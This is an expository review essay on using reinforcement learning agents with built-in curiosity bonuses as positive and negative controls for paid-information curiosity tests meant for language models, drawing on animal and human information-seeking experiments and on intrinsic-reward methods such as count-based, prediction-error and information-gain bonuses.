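# Reinforcement learning agents with built-in curiosity as positive controls for curiosity tests

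## Background: curiosity, intrinsic reward and control experiments

Curiosity is a drive to seek information for its own sake. Researchers who study it in people and animals often use a paid-information test, in which the subject can give up some reward, such as money or food, for non-instrumental information, meaning information that will not help it obtain more reward. Some researchers use the word curiosity only for this behaviour. *Comparative curiosity*, a study of great apes and children, reports their view that an animal is curious only if it gives up reward for information, gains no strategic benefit from that information, and gives up more when there is more to learn.

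An experimenter can give the same kind of test to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose the model plays a game for points and, on each round, can give up a few points to read a fact that has no bearing on the game. If it chooses to read the fact, it may be curious, but it may also have taken the offer as a hint about what the experimenter hopes to see, or be imitating the people in its training text, who often want to know things. If it declines, it may lack curiosity, be too weakly curious to give up the points, or treat "score points" as an order that overrides everything else. Neither result shows whether the test can distinguish a curious model from an incurious one.

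The studies reviewed here do not settle whether a language model that gives up reward for useless information wants that information. In animals, giving up reward for useless signals appears to reflect curiosity, according to the review *To know or not to know?*, but the data also support other interpretations, and the most convincing evidence comes mainly from a single species, the rhesus macaque. For language models, there is less agreement even on what to measure. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) counted the questions that assistants asked users in four collections of conversations and classed 17 to 28% of them as curiosity-oriented, but explicitly attributed no inner state to the models. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) use "environmental curiosity" to mean whether a model working on a task follows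 up what it discovers along the way. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which adapts experiments from animal behaviour research, acknowledges that there is no formal definition of a preference in a language model.

One possible remedy is to try the test first on a subject whose motives the experimenter has set by hand. Reinforcement learning supplies candidates.

### Reinforcement learning and the curiosity bonus

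Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called the agent, learns through trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action, such as moving left. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

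That total usually counts near rewards for more than distant ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away: at γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and two further steps of delay bring it down to 0.84. A short corridor with a prize at one end shows what this does to behaviour. At γ = 0 the agent sees value only in the last step before the prize and has no reason to walk towards it from further off. At γ = 1 every route that gets there eventually is as good as any other, so dawdling costs nothing. At γ = 0.9 the last step is worth 1, the step before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81, and the agent takes the shortest path. Discounting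 matters for curiosity tests as well. An agent with a low γ may refuse to pay now for information that arrives several steps later, however much it would value the information on arrival.

So far the reward comes from the task: points in a game, or a prize in a maze. This is extrinsic reward. Many designers add an intrinsic reward, or curiosity bonus, which the agent's own learning algorithm computes from the agent's experience. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) puts the difference in terms of who controls what. The designer of a learning algorithm has to take the extrinsic reward as it stands, whereas the intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm; the agent can then optimise for both in the same way. (Psychologists use the term differently, for the satisfaction a person finds in an activity itself.) The usual recipe, in the form that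 Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is a sum:

r = r_ext + η · r_int

Here η is the bonus weight, which sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic reward. Designers can hold it constant or let it shrink during training. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give each of the two terms its own weight, and either weight can be zero.

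In an invented example, one lever gives 10 points, and another gives 9 points and reveals a fact for which the agent's bonus is 2. The second lever is worth 9 + 2η to the agent, so the agent chooses it whenever η is above 0.5. With η = 0.3, the agent takes the 10 points, just as it would with η = 0, so a test with this one-point difference fails to detect the curiosity bonus in its reward.

Curiosity bonuses reward different things. A count-based agent earns its bonus in states it has seldom visited, a prediction-error agent when it wrongly predicts the next observation, and an information-gain agent when an observation changes its beliefs about how the world works or about some hidden outcome. Any of these bonuses can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained prediction-error agents in 54 simulated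 environments, 48 of them Atari video games, with no extrinsic reward. One version of the agent still collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated as play goes on, and losing all one's lives brings back the familiar full wall, so an agent that seeks the unpredictable also keeps the ball in play and scores. An agent with a high score may therefore be seeking only points or ignoring them entirely, and a test that distinguishes these cases has to make the agent choose between reward and information.

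Engineers tend to regard that conflict as a defect. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may lead the trained policy away from the best solution to the task, and they favour bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. A positive control, however, needs a bonus that still influences the agent's behaviour during the test.

### Controls, sensitivity and specificity

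A positive control is a case in which the thing tested for is known to be present, and a negative control is one in which it is known to be absent. A working test must detect it only in the positive control. The laboratory test for the virus that causes COVID-19 uses both. It repeatedly copies a stretch of the virus's genetic material until a fluorescent signal becomes visible. According to *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, laboratories run purified water alongside the patients' samples as a negative control. The water should give no signal, and if it does, the whole batch of results is suspect. Laboratories also run synthetic viral RNA as a positive control, which should give a signal after a predictable number of copying rounds.

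At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out test kits, and state laboratories reported signals where there was no viral material. The agency's inquiry, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, traced the fault to two unrelated causes. Synthetic template had contaminated one component while the materials were in a research laboratory for quality assessment. In another component, two ingredients bound to each other and triggered copying without any viral material. The laboratories could tell from the false signals that something was wrong, but the CDC had to investigate to find the causes.

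The virus test also includes a set of ingredients that detects a human gene, to confirm that the laboratory extracted genetic material from the sample. Without this check, a failed extraction would give the same result as a sample from an uninfected patient. The equivalent in a curiosity test is a check that the subject understood the choice, because a model that misread the rules would give up nothing for information, just as an incurious model would.

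For a curiosity test, the positive control would be an agent trained with a curiosity bonus, and the natural negative control is the same agent trained with the bonus weight set to zero. Researchers already build such pairs for other reasons. For example, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares two bonuses with a no-bonus control to see how each works with different kinds of memory.

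With many controls of each sort, an experimenter can put numbers on the test. Suppose 100 agents have the drive, 100 lack it, and the test gives these (invented) results:

| | Drive present | Drive absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports curiosity | 90 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) |
| Test reports no curiosity | 10 (false negatives) | 80 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of curious agents that the test detects, here 90 out of 100. Specificity is the share of non-curious agents that it correctly classifies as not curious, here 80 out of 100. Neither number means much alone, because a test that classifies every agent as curious has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Both also depend on which agents are sampled. If all 100 curious agents have a large bonus weight, a sensitivity of 90% is little evidence that the test detects weak curiosity.

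Even an accurate test can produce mostly false positives when the trait is rare. Nobody knows what proportion of language models are curious, but suppose it were one in ten and the test worked on them exactly as in the table. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 curious ones and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900, so two out of three positive results would be false. Negative results would be more reliable, since only 10 of the 730 models that tested negative would be curious.

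Positive controls matter most when a test finds nothing. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) looked inside Gemma 4 12B for signs that it attributed an intent to harm to a whistleblower in a story. When the whistleblower reported a colleague internally or to the authorities, the reading was only 0.10 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright. Either the model attributed little malice or the method could not detect it. When they added a sentence saying that the whistleblower wanted to harm his colleague, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. This showed that the method could detect the motive, so the low reading was evidence that the model had attributed little of it. The study concerns motives that a model attributes to somebody else, which an experimenter can plant simply by writing them into the text.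 Planting a motive in the test subject itself takes more work, and reinforcement learning offers one way to do it.

### The argument and its premises

The proposal to check curiosity tests on reinforcement learning agents before using them on language models rests on three premises:

1. A test for curiosity must detect the drive where it is known to be present.
2. Agents with a curiosity bonus have such a drive.
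3. Success on these agents says something about how the test will perform on language models.

It is reasonable to require that a test detect curiosity where it is known to exist, as long as the test is also run on negative controls. The other two premises are more doubtful, and how much this matters depends on the result. If the test misses agents that really are curious, that counts against it whether or not the agents resemble language models, though the experimenter should first check that the agents had a fair chance, including that the test didn't require a larger sacrifice than they could be expected to make. If the test detects their curiosity, the experimenter still needs a reason to think it would also work on language models.

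An agent with built-in curiosity can serve as a positive control only for the kind of information that its intrinsic reward favours. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that shows random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates the display, so it has nothing to learn from it. They prove that, for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the count-based reward they study skips the inspection. The same holds at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 for two rewards that favour hard-to-predict observations. The proofs concern policies that maximise reward exactly,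 which a trained agent may not do. Still, if an agent trained on one of these rewards skipped the inspection, an experimenter would be wrong to blame the test, because the reward favours varied observations rather than finding out whether the alarm will ring.

Ady and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*. They argue that intrinsic rewards produce behaviour "conceptually unlike curiosity". When a person wonders how a novel ends and turns to the last chapter, the situation that raises the question is different from the one that answers it. Agents that run on intrinsic reward, they argue, do not separate the two. If they are right, the usual bonus agents are controls for novelty-seeking or something close to it, and a test that detects them may still miss the kind of curiosity in which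 an agent wants the answer to a particular question.

Success with these agents may not carry over to language models, and epidemiologists have faced a similar problem. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series*, which draws on studies of vaccine safety, advises that a control comparison should be close enough to the comparison of interest that the same biases are likely to affect both. Small reinforcement learning agents do poorly by that standard. They typically start with no knowledge and choose from a short fixed list of actions, while a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and acts through language. A language model could mislead the experimenter by taking the offer as a hint, imitating curious people or obeying an instruction to score points. An agent that has never read a sentence can do none of these, so a test could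 have perfect sensitivity and specificity on such agents and still give misleading results when a language model does any of them.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that checks a paid-information test on agents with and without a curiosity bonus and then gives that test to a language model, though an informal trial may exist on a blog or forum. Parts of this procedure are in use. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* models human participants as agents that seek novelty, surprise or information alongside money, and finds that the novelty-seeking agent describes them best. It uses the agents to explain people's choices, not to check a test.

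The closest published proposal is in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that a curious language-model agent should prefer the more informative of several actions with similar value for the task, and that this preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal. The same system would then serve as both positive and negative control. They do not run the test, and the agent would make no real sacrifice by choosing the informative action, since the actions are worth about the same. The test also requires an intrinsic signal that experimenters can locate and switch off, which an ordinary language model lacks. For systems whose workings are hidden, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend saying that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" until someone tests them, rather than that the system is not curious.

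## What a paid-information test measures

A paid-information test records choices, and several motives can lead to the same choice. *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes* (Wang and Hayden, 2019) applies the three criteria mentioned earlier: the subject gives up reward for the information, the information has no strategic benefit, and the amount of reward given up depends on how much there is to learn. Each criterion rules out some motives other than curiosity.

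The sacrifice matters because a choice without one reveals little about curiosity. A monkey that gets the same amount of water either way may choose the informative option out of habit or because it likes the colour. If choosing that option means getting less water, a monkey that cares only about water has a reason to refuse it. A subject that isn't curious can still pass if it misunderstands the offer, chooses carelessly or doesn't care about the reward. Requiring a sacrifice also misses weak curiosity, as in the earlier example of the two levers.

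The information must bring no benefit, so that the test does not mistake investment for curiosity. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, give the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether share prices will rise. Someone who expects to make more than $100 from the answer should pay, whether or not they are curious. An experimenter may still fail to meet this condition by overlooking a use that the subject has for the information.

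Without the link between price and amount, a subject could pass simply by liking the informative option. It might enjoy making a picture appear on a screen and pay a cent for it every time, whether or not the picture told it anything. Wang and Hayden measure the amount of information by Shannon entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units called bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, a gamble with a 90% chance of winning about 0.47, and a draw from four equally likely prizes 2. An outcome that is already certain carries none, so a subject that pays to learn it is paying for something else.

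### Paying to know sooner

Most of these experiments use an early-cue task. The subject chooses between two options, each of which leads to an uncertain reward after a delay. During the delay, one option produces a cue that reveals what the reward will be, and the other produces a similar-looking cue that is unrelated to the reward. The subject eventually learns the outcome with either option, so its choice affects only when it finds out.

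Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave this choice to two macaques, which chose by looking at one of two coloured targets. A few seconds later the monkey received a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever colour it had picked. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always. The researchers worried that advance notice might let the monkeys enjoy the water more, for instance by tensing their cheeks to swish it around, so they ran a second version. In this one an informative cue always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys could choose only whether to have the information at once or a little later. Both preferred to have it at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched too, so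 they were not just following a favourite colour. But in both versions the monkeys showed their preference without having to give anything up for the information.

Later experiments tested whether animals would give up some reward for information. According to the University of Rochester, Blanchard, Hayden and their colleagues found that monkeys would choose a gamble that revealed its result immediately even when it offered up to 25% less water than one that made them wait to find out.

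Bennett and colleagues adapted the task for people. On each trial, a participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents and waited 18 seconds to find out. The participant first chose one of two sets of five cards, and the chosen cards turned over one at a time during the wait. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss. In the other set, the colours meant nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only from a win so that nobody could lose money. A price of 5 cents therefore reduced expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5. The researchers told participants that their choice of cards did not affect the lottery.

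The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. A participant who chose those cards every time would have given up only about 11%. The information was free on a quarter of the trials, so the 44% overstates how often people paid. But even if everyone took the information whenever it was free, they must also have bought it on about a quarter of the trials where it had a price. People bought less as the price rose. If they had been buying information only to work out the rules, one would expect their interest to fade over the seven blocks of the experiment, but it did not fade significantly.

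*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with 565 people, and a version for four monkeys. Each offer showed four stacks of coins, and the computer paid out one of them at random. The stacks varied in average height and in how unequal they were, and the colour of the offer indicated whether choosing it would reveal the result. People chose the informative offer 69% of the time. They received their money in a lump sum at the end, so those who declined the information never saw the result of that trial. The human version therefore differs slightly from a pure early-cue task, but people behaved consistently in another version that revealed every result before the trial ended.

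### The maximum price

Figures such as 44% and 69% are hard to compare because they depend on which prices the experimenter chose. A more useful measure is the maximum price, the most expected reward that the subject will give up for the information. For the agent with the two levers, the maximum price was 2η points, where η is the bonus weight.

The simplest way to find it is to raise the price until the subject stops buying. Real subjects don't stop cleanly, and researchers often describe their choices with a logistic curve:

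P(informative) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − c)))

Here c is the expected reward the subject gives up for the information, v is the most it would give up, and β is how consistently it chooses the option it values more. When c equals v, the subject is indifferent and chooses each option half the time. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to their participants' choices and found that they were indifferent at 1.00 cent, or 17% of the average expected reward of an offer. One of their monkeys would give up 0.048 ml of juice, or 16%.

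The curve also shows why an occasional purchase is weak evidence of curiosity. Suppose β is 1 when c and v are in cents. A subject with no interest in the information (v = 0) will still choose it 38% of the time when it costs half a cent and 8% of the time when it costs 2.5 cents, through carelessness alone. A subject that values it at one cent will choose it 62% and 18% of the time. Bennett and colleagues first tested whether people bought information more than 0% of the time, which a careless and incurious person would also do. Their second analysis is more convincing. They fitted two models to each person's choices. Both allowed for carelessness, but only one included a value for the information itself. The model with that value fitted better for 37 of the 40 people, and it remained the better model overall when the researchers left out the free trials.

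An experimenter can also ask subjects directly how much they would pay for information. In *Real or bogus* (2018), a study of susceptibility to phishing, participants could pay to learn which lottery had determined their payment, and 55% were willing to pay something. People have little reason to answer honestly unless their answer has consequences. A common solution is to have the subject name a maximum price before a computer draws a price at random. The subject buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than the maximum, and otherwise pays nothing. A subject who overstates the maximum may pay more than the information is worth to them, and one who understates it may miss a price they would have accepted, so the best strategy is to tell the truth.

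However the experimenter finds it, the most reward a subject will give up for information reflects how much it values information relative to reward. The amount can be high because the subject badly wants to know, or because it cares little about the reward. A subject that is indifferent to points would give up any number of them. To detect this, the experimenter can include trials in which neither option is informative and one gives more reward. If the subject doesn't reliably choose the larger reward, giving up reward for information in other trials isn't a sacrifice. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues varied both expected reward and information in their offers, and found that expected reward strongly influenced the choices of all the monkeys and nearly all the people.

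The price also doesn't show what the subject gets from the information. In the model that Bennett and colleagues favour, people pay because they dislike remaining uncertain. They point out that the model can be rewritten so that people pay because they enjoy learning, and that both versions predict exactly the same choices. They suggest that brain recordings might distinguish the two, since the brain processes pleasant and unpleasant things in different circuits. Someone who thinks of curiosity as an appetite rather than relief from discomfort will need more than a paid-information test to detect it.

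### Paying to know what might have been

In an early-cue task, the information is about an upcoming reward. Animals learn to value things that regularly precede a reward, so they may choose the cue for that reason alone, as Wang and Hayden acknowledge. Their counterfactual task removes this possibility by offering information about a reward the subject has already turned down.

Macaques chose between gambles for water, one of which, if chosen, would also reveal the outcome of the gamble they had rejected. That outcome could not tell them about any water to come. *Counterfactual curiosity* (Fitzgibbon and Murayama, 2022) reports that the monkeys chose the informative gamble more often than chance would predict, even when its expected reward was lower, and were more willing to forgo water when the entropy was higher. The result therefore meets all three of Wang and Hayden's criteria, but only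 if the monkeys already knew the odds. A monkey that is still unsure how often a type of gamble yields water can learn something useful from every outcome, including those of gambles it did not choose.

People also make sacrifices for this kind of information. In a game that Fitzgibbon and Murayama describe, a player decides how far to inflate a balloon. Each pump earns points, but the balloon bursts at a random limit and the player then wins nothing. After each round, the player can find out the limit. Players accepted delays and physical effort to see it and, to a lesser extent, gave up money, although the answer tended to make them feel worse. They still wanted to know when the game had only one round and they could not use the answer on a later balloon. Four- and five-year-olds behaved similarly in a card game with pretend X-ray glasses. Three quarters of them used the glasses at least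 some of the time to look at the card they had not chosen, and a chance to replay the round made no difference.

It is harder to keep the information useless when a test has many rounds. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) had 38 people play the balloon game in a brain scanner, in two runs of up to 40 rounds. People had to wait up to six seconds to see the limit. After rounds in which the balloon did not burst, they asked to see it 52% of the time, and less often when the wait was longer. When they learned they could have pumped much further, they tended to pump more on the next round.

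The information may have had some practical use to players, although Lau and colleagues regard it as having none because the computer set each limit at random. One limit does not predict the next, but a player who doesn't know the range or average of the limits can learn about them by seeing many. These players were also rather cautious, choosing 5.1 pumps on average when the average balloon could take 6.1. The single-round version avoids the problem, and so would telling players in advance exactly how likely each limit is, provided they believed it.

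### Useless to whom?

The balloon game raises a wider question about what "non-instrumental" means. An experimenter can ensure that information doesn't increase the amount of reward in the laboratory, but the information may still help the subject in some other way, or the subject may act as if it did. The review *To know or not to know?* considers both possibilities for animals.

One possible explanation is preparation. A rat that knows food is coming can't get more of it, but it can salivate or move towards the feeder, and if it knows nothing is coming it can save its energy. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka designed their second task to control for this. According to the review, preparation is also a less plausible explanation when the animal gives up a large part of the meal for the information, since getting ready to eat is unlikely to be worth that much.

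The other possibility is that the animal is applying a foraging habit that doesn't suit the laboratory. In the wild, an animal that learns no food is coming can leave and look elsewhere. In the laboratory it has to wait for the next trial, but it may still choose as if it could leave. Suppose each trial lasts 10 seconds, and an informative option gives food on one trial in ten while an uninformative one gives food on five in ten. The uninformative option is five times as good. But if the animal ignores the time it spends waiting after it learns no food is coming, it counts one reward per 10 seconds from the informative option. It counts only one per 20 seconds from the uninformative option, because there it never learns early that no food is coming and so counts all the waiting time. It then chooses the worse option while trying to get as much food as it can.

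Giving up an extreme amount of reward for information is not always better evidence of curiosity than giving up a moderate amount. Pigeons and starlings prefer informative options that yield a fifth as much reward as the alternative. If the amount given up were enough to measure curiosity, they would be among the most curious animals tested, but the foraging account predicts this behaviour without any curiosity. Rats lose their preference for information when it means giving up a great deal of reward. The original foraging account could not explain this, though later work with pigeons extended it to cover differences between species. Goldfish showed no preference for advance information even after they had learned how the options worked.

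Fitzgibbon and Murayama suggest something similar for people. Knowing what would have happened is often useful, so people may come to value such knowledge in general, through experience or evolution, and keep seeking it even where it is useless. Whether this counts against curiosity depends on what the subject has come to value. Hunger presumably evolved because eating keeps animals alive, but a hungry animal wants food, not survival. In the same way, a person may want knowledge for its own sake because it was useful to their ancestors. The foraging account is different because it describes an animal that values only food and miscounts the time needed to get it. Someone who wrongly believes the information will win them more money is also pursuing reward.

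Experimenters can check for that mistaken belief in people by asking them. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire after the experiment. The people who paid more for information when outcomes were more uncertain were mainly those who had understood that an offer's colour indicated whether it was informative, not how many coins it would pay.

### Whether the price rises with the information

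In the same experiment, people would pay an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes and 0.72 cents for information about outcomes that were already certain. The difference is in the direction Wang and Hayden require, but people would still pay most of the price when there was nothing to learn. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted an extra visual cue or confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. Without the certain outcomes for comparison, an experimenter could have mistaken the full 1.06 cents for what people would pay to resolve uncertainty.

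The link between price and uncertainty is also easier to find in a group than in an individual. All four monkeys showed it clearly. The estimated effect was positive in 60% of the people, but positive and statistically significant in only about 12%. A test that required a significant effect from each person would have classified nearly nine in ten as not curious. Some of them may have lacked the effect, and others may have made too few choices to reveal a small one.

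The result can also depend on how information is measured. Doubling every prize in a gamble doubles the standard deviation of the prizes, which Bromberg-Martin and colleagues used to measure uncertainty in their initial analysis. It leaves the entropy unchanged because the probabilities stay the same. In the University of Rochester's account, the monkeys were more curious when the stakes were higher. A subject that gives up more reward for information only because the stakes are higher would pass a test that uses standard deviation but fail one that uses entropy.

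Curiosity may not always increase with uncertainty. Lau and colleagues expected players who had stopped after two or three pumps to be less certain of the balloon's limit than those who had reached nine or ten. But after successful rounds, the number of pumps did not predict whether people asked to see the limit. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026), Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues let Japanese macaques press buttons that made a puppet appear on a touchscreen, without a food or drink reward. When the monkeys could perceive the differences in how unpredictable the puppet's position was, their choices shifted from the lower and higher levels towards the intermediate one. The monkeys gave up nothing to make their choices, so the study doesn't measure the most they would give up, but it suggests that a curious animal might give up less for the most uncertain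 option than for a moderately uncertain one.

Wang and Hayden's wording allows for this, since it requires only that the price depend "systematically" on the amount of information. A test that requires the price to rise steadily would wrongly exclude a subject whose interest peaks at a moderate amount of information. But if the experimenter accepts any pattern in the data, the criterion excludes very little, so the experimenter has to specify the expected curve before running the test.

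## What it means for an agent to be curious by construction

The second premise of the argument is that an agent with a curiosity bonus has a drive that the test should detect. This may be false because the bonus rewards something other than the information the test offers, or because it affects training without leaving the agent with a lasting disposition to seek that information. "Curious by construction" describes the reward that the designer writes, and training determines whether the finished agent has the drive.

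### Five kinds of bonus

A count-based agent earns less each time it returns to a state. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, start from the formula

r_int = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. A video game seldom shows exactly the same screen twice, so in practice they count visits to similar screens.

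A prediction-error agent trains a model, f, that forecasts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. Its bonus is the squared error of the forecast:

r_int = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

If the agent expects a ball at position 3 and the ball appears at position 5, it earns a reward of 4, the square of the error. Burda and colleagues mostly compute the error on a compressed description of the screen, because errors on raw pixels may come largely from small, irrelevant details.

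Random network distillation uses a different kind of error to measure novelty. The designer creates a neural network, g, with random weights and never trains it. A second network, ĝ, learns to reproduce the output of g on everything the agent sees, and the bonus is its remaining error:

r_int = ‖ĝ(s) − g(s)‖²

After training on thousands of frames from one room, ĝ matches g closely there and the bonus is small. The first frame of a new room produces a larger error. The output of g is an arbitrary training target for ĝ, used so that the error indicates how unfamiliar the scene is.

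An information-gain agent earns the reduction in its uncertainty, with entropy H as the measure:

r_int = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

Suppose the agent knows that a lever always opens the same door, and thinks the left and right doors are equally likely. The first pull shows which door it opens and earns the agent 1 bit, and later pulls earn nothing. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) discusses this version, in which the beliefs are about how the world works.

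When an agent is rewarded for how much an observation changes its beliefs, the reward depends on which beliefs the designer put into the formula. For example, an agent that knows a coin is fair and sees it land heads earns 0 bits if the formula uses beliefs about how the coin works, but 1 bit if it uses beliefs about how this toss came out.

Some researchers instead measure how far the agent's beliefs have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines information gain this way. For an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, the divergence and the fall in entropy are equal on average, but they can differ for a single observation. If an agent is 90% sure that something is true and a surprising observation lowers this to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so the entropy formula gives a penalty of 0.53, while the divergence formula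 gives a bonus of 0.74.

A learning-progress agent earns the improvement in its forecasts:

r_int = e_before − e_after

where the two errors are those of the agent's model on the same observation, before and after the model learns from it. An error that falls from 4 to 1 earns 3. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both this kind of bonus and the prediction-error bonus in 1991, as Bhaskara and Wang recount in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026).

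### The noisy television

These bonuses behave differently when an environment contains randomness that no agent can learn to predict. For example, a television might jump to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of one in eight. In the general form of the prediction-error bonus, the agent earns −log₂ p, where p is the probability its model gave to the outcome. Even with a perfect model, the agent therefore keeps earning 3 bits for every press.

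Burda and colleagues ran this thought experiment, known as the noisy-TV problem, as a real experiment because they had not seen the effect in their game experiments. They used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently.

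The experiment compares only two versions of the prediction-error bonus. For the other bonuses, the predictions about an agent that watches for a long time come from the formulas. The table assumes that the information-gain and learning-progress agents have models good enough to recognise pure noise.

| Bonus | A few channels in random order | Random pictures that never repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Fades | Persists |
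| Prediction error | Persists | Persists |
| Random network distillation | Fades | Persists |
| Information gain about how the world works | Fades | Fades |
| Learning progress | Fades | Fades |

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested an agent with a random-network-distillation bonus in their "Random Disco Maze", where every piece of wall changes colour at random at every step, so the agent practically never sees the same picture twice. The agent learned to avoid the walls, since hitting one ended the episode. It did not learn to explore, because it could keep getting new pictures by stepping back and forth between two squares.

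Their own agent did explore the maze. It describes each screen using a network that learns to work out which action led from one screen to the next. The wall colours do not help with that, so the network tends to leave them out of its descriptions. The agent then counts how often it has seen each description.

A fully trained agent can also be so attracted to noise that it gives up real reward. Lidayan and colleagues built a small world of eight positions, with a reward at the far end and a "television" near the start that moved the agent at random between two neighbouring positions. The agent could learn nothing from these random moves, but when its prediction-error bonus had a large enough weight, it reliably settled at the television and collected almost none of the reward.

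Later work tries to reward only what the agent can learn. Hou and colleagues reward a form of learning progress. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the error would have been before the last round of training. The bonus is the predicted old error minus the actual new one. The second network matters because a single old error may be small by luck, making real progress look like a loss. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. In tests that included a noisy 3D maze and Atari games, their agent visited more of the maze and scored more points than agents with earlier bonuses.

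Bhaskara and Wang reward the agent for its prediction error minus an estimate of the error that training cannot remove. If the error is 5 both at a television and in a new corridor, and the estimate is 5 at the television and 0 in the corridor, the agent receives a reward of 0 at the television and 5 in the corridor. The estimate can become accurate early, because it is easier to learn how unpredictable something is than to predict it. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, this agent learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents with prediction-error, count-based or random-network-distillation bonuses.

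Noise-resistant bonuses are improvements for an engineer, but they can make an agent less suitable as a control. The result of a fair lottery is noise because, once an agent knows the odds, seeing who won doesn't improve its forecasts of later draws. Many people and monkeys give up some reward to learn the result, but a noise-resistant bonus would give the agent no reason to do so. For a test based on lotteries, a bonus for information gain about the hidden outcome is the natural match.

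### From the bonus to the drive

Even a bonus for the right kind of information may no longer affect the agent's choices by the time of the test. In the earlier example of two levers, one gave 10 points and the other gave 9 points and a fact with a bonus of 2. Suppose the bonus weight is 1 and the bonus is count-based, shrinking to 2/√n on the nth pull. The informative lever is then worth 11 on the first pull, 10 on the fourth and 9.2 on the hundredth. If the agent practises for a hundred rounds before the test, it will choose the lever that gives 10 points. A finding of no curiosity would then be correct, even though the training code contains a curiosity bonus.

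Human curiosity also ends once a person has the answer, but a new question can start it again. Each round of a paid-information test raises a new question about what that round's prize will be. A count-based agent instead counts its visits to the screens where answers appear, and those screens soon become familiar even though each answer is new.

A second problem arises if the experimenter freezes the agent's weights before the test. The agent then no longer responds to the bonus as a reward, and its behaviour depends on the policy it learned in training. Lidayan and colleagues distinguish a learning algorithm, which chooses actions based on everything that has happened so far, from an ordinary policy, which chooses them based on the current state alone. An agent with a frozen policy of the second kind cannot tell whether a room is new. It may keep returning to a room that earned a large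 bonus early in training, out of habit rather than a drive to find things out, even if the experimenter moves the information somewhere else.

The agent in *Never Give Up* can react to novelty without any change to its weights, because it remembers what has happened in the current episode (one play of the game) and receives its latest bonus as an input at each step, alongside the picture on the screen. It still receives the bonus as an input during evaluation.

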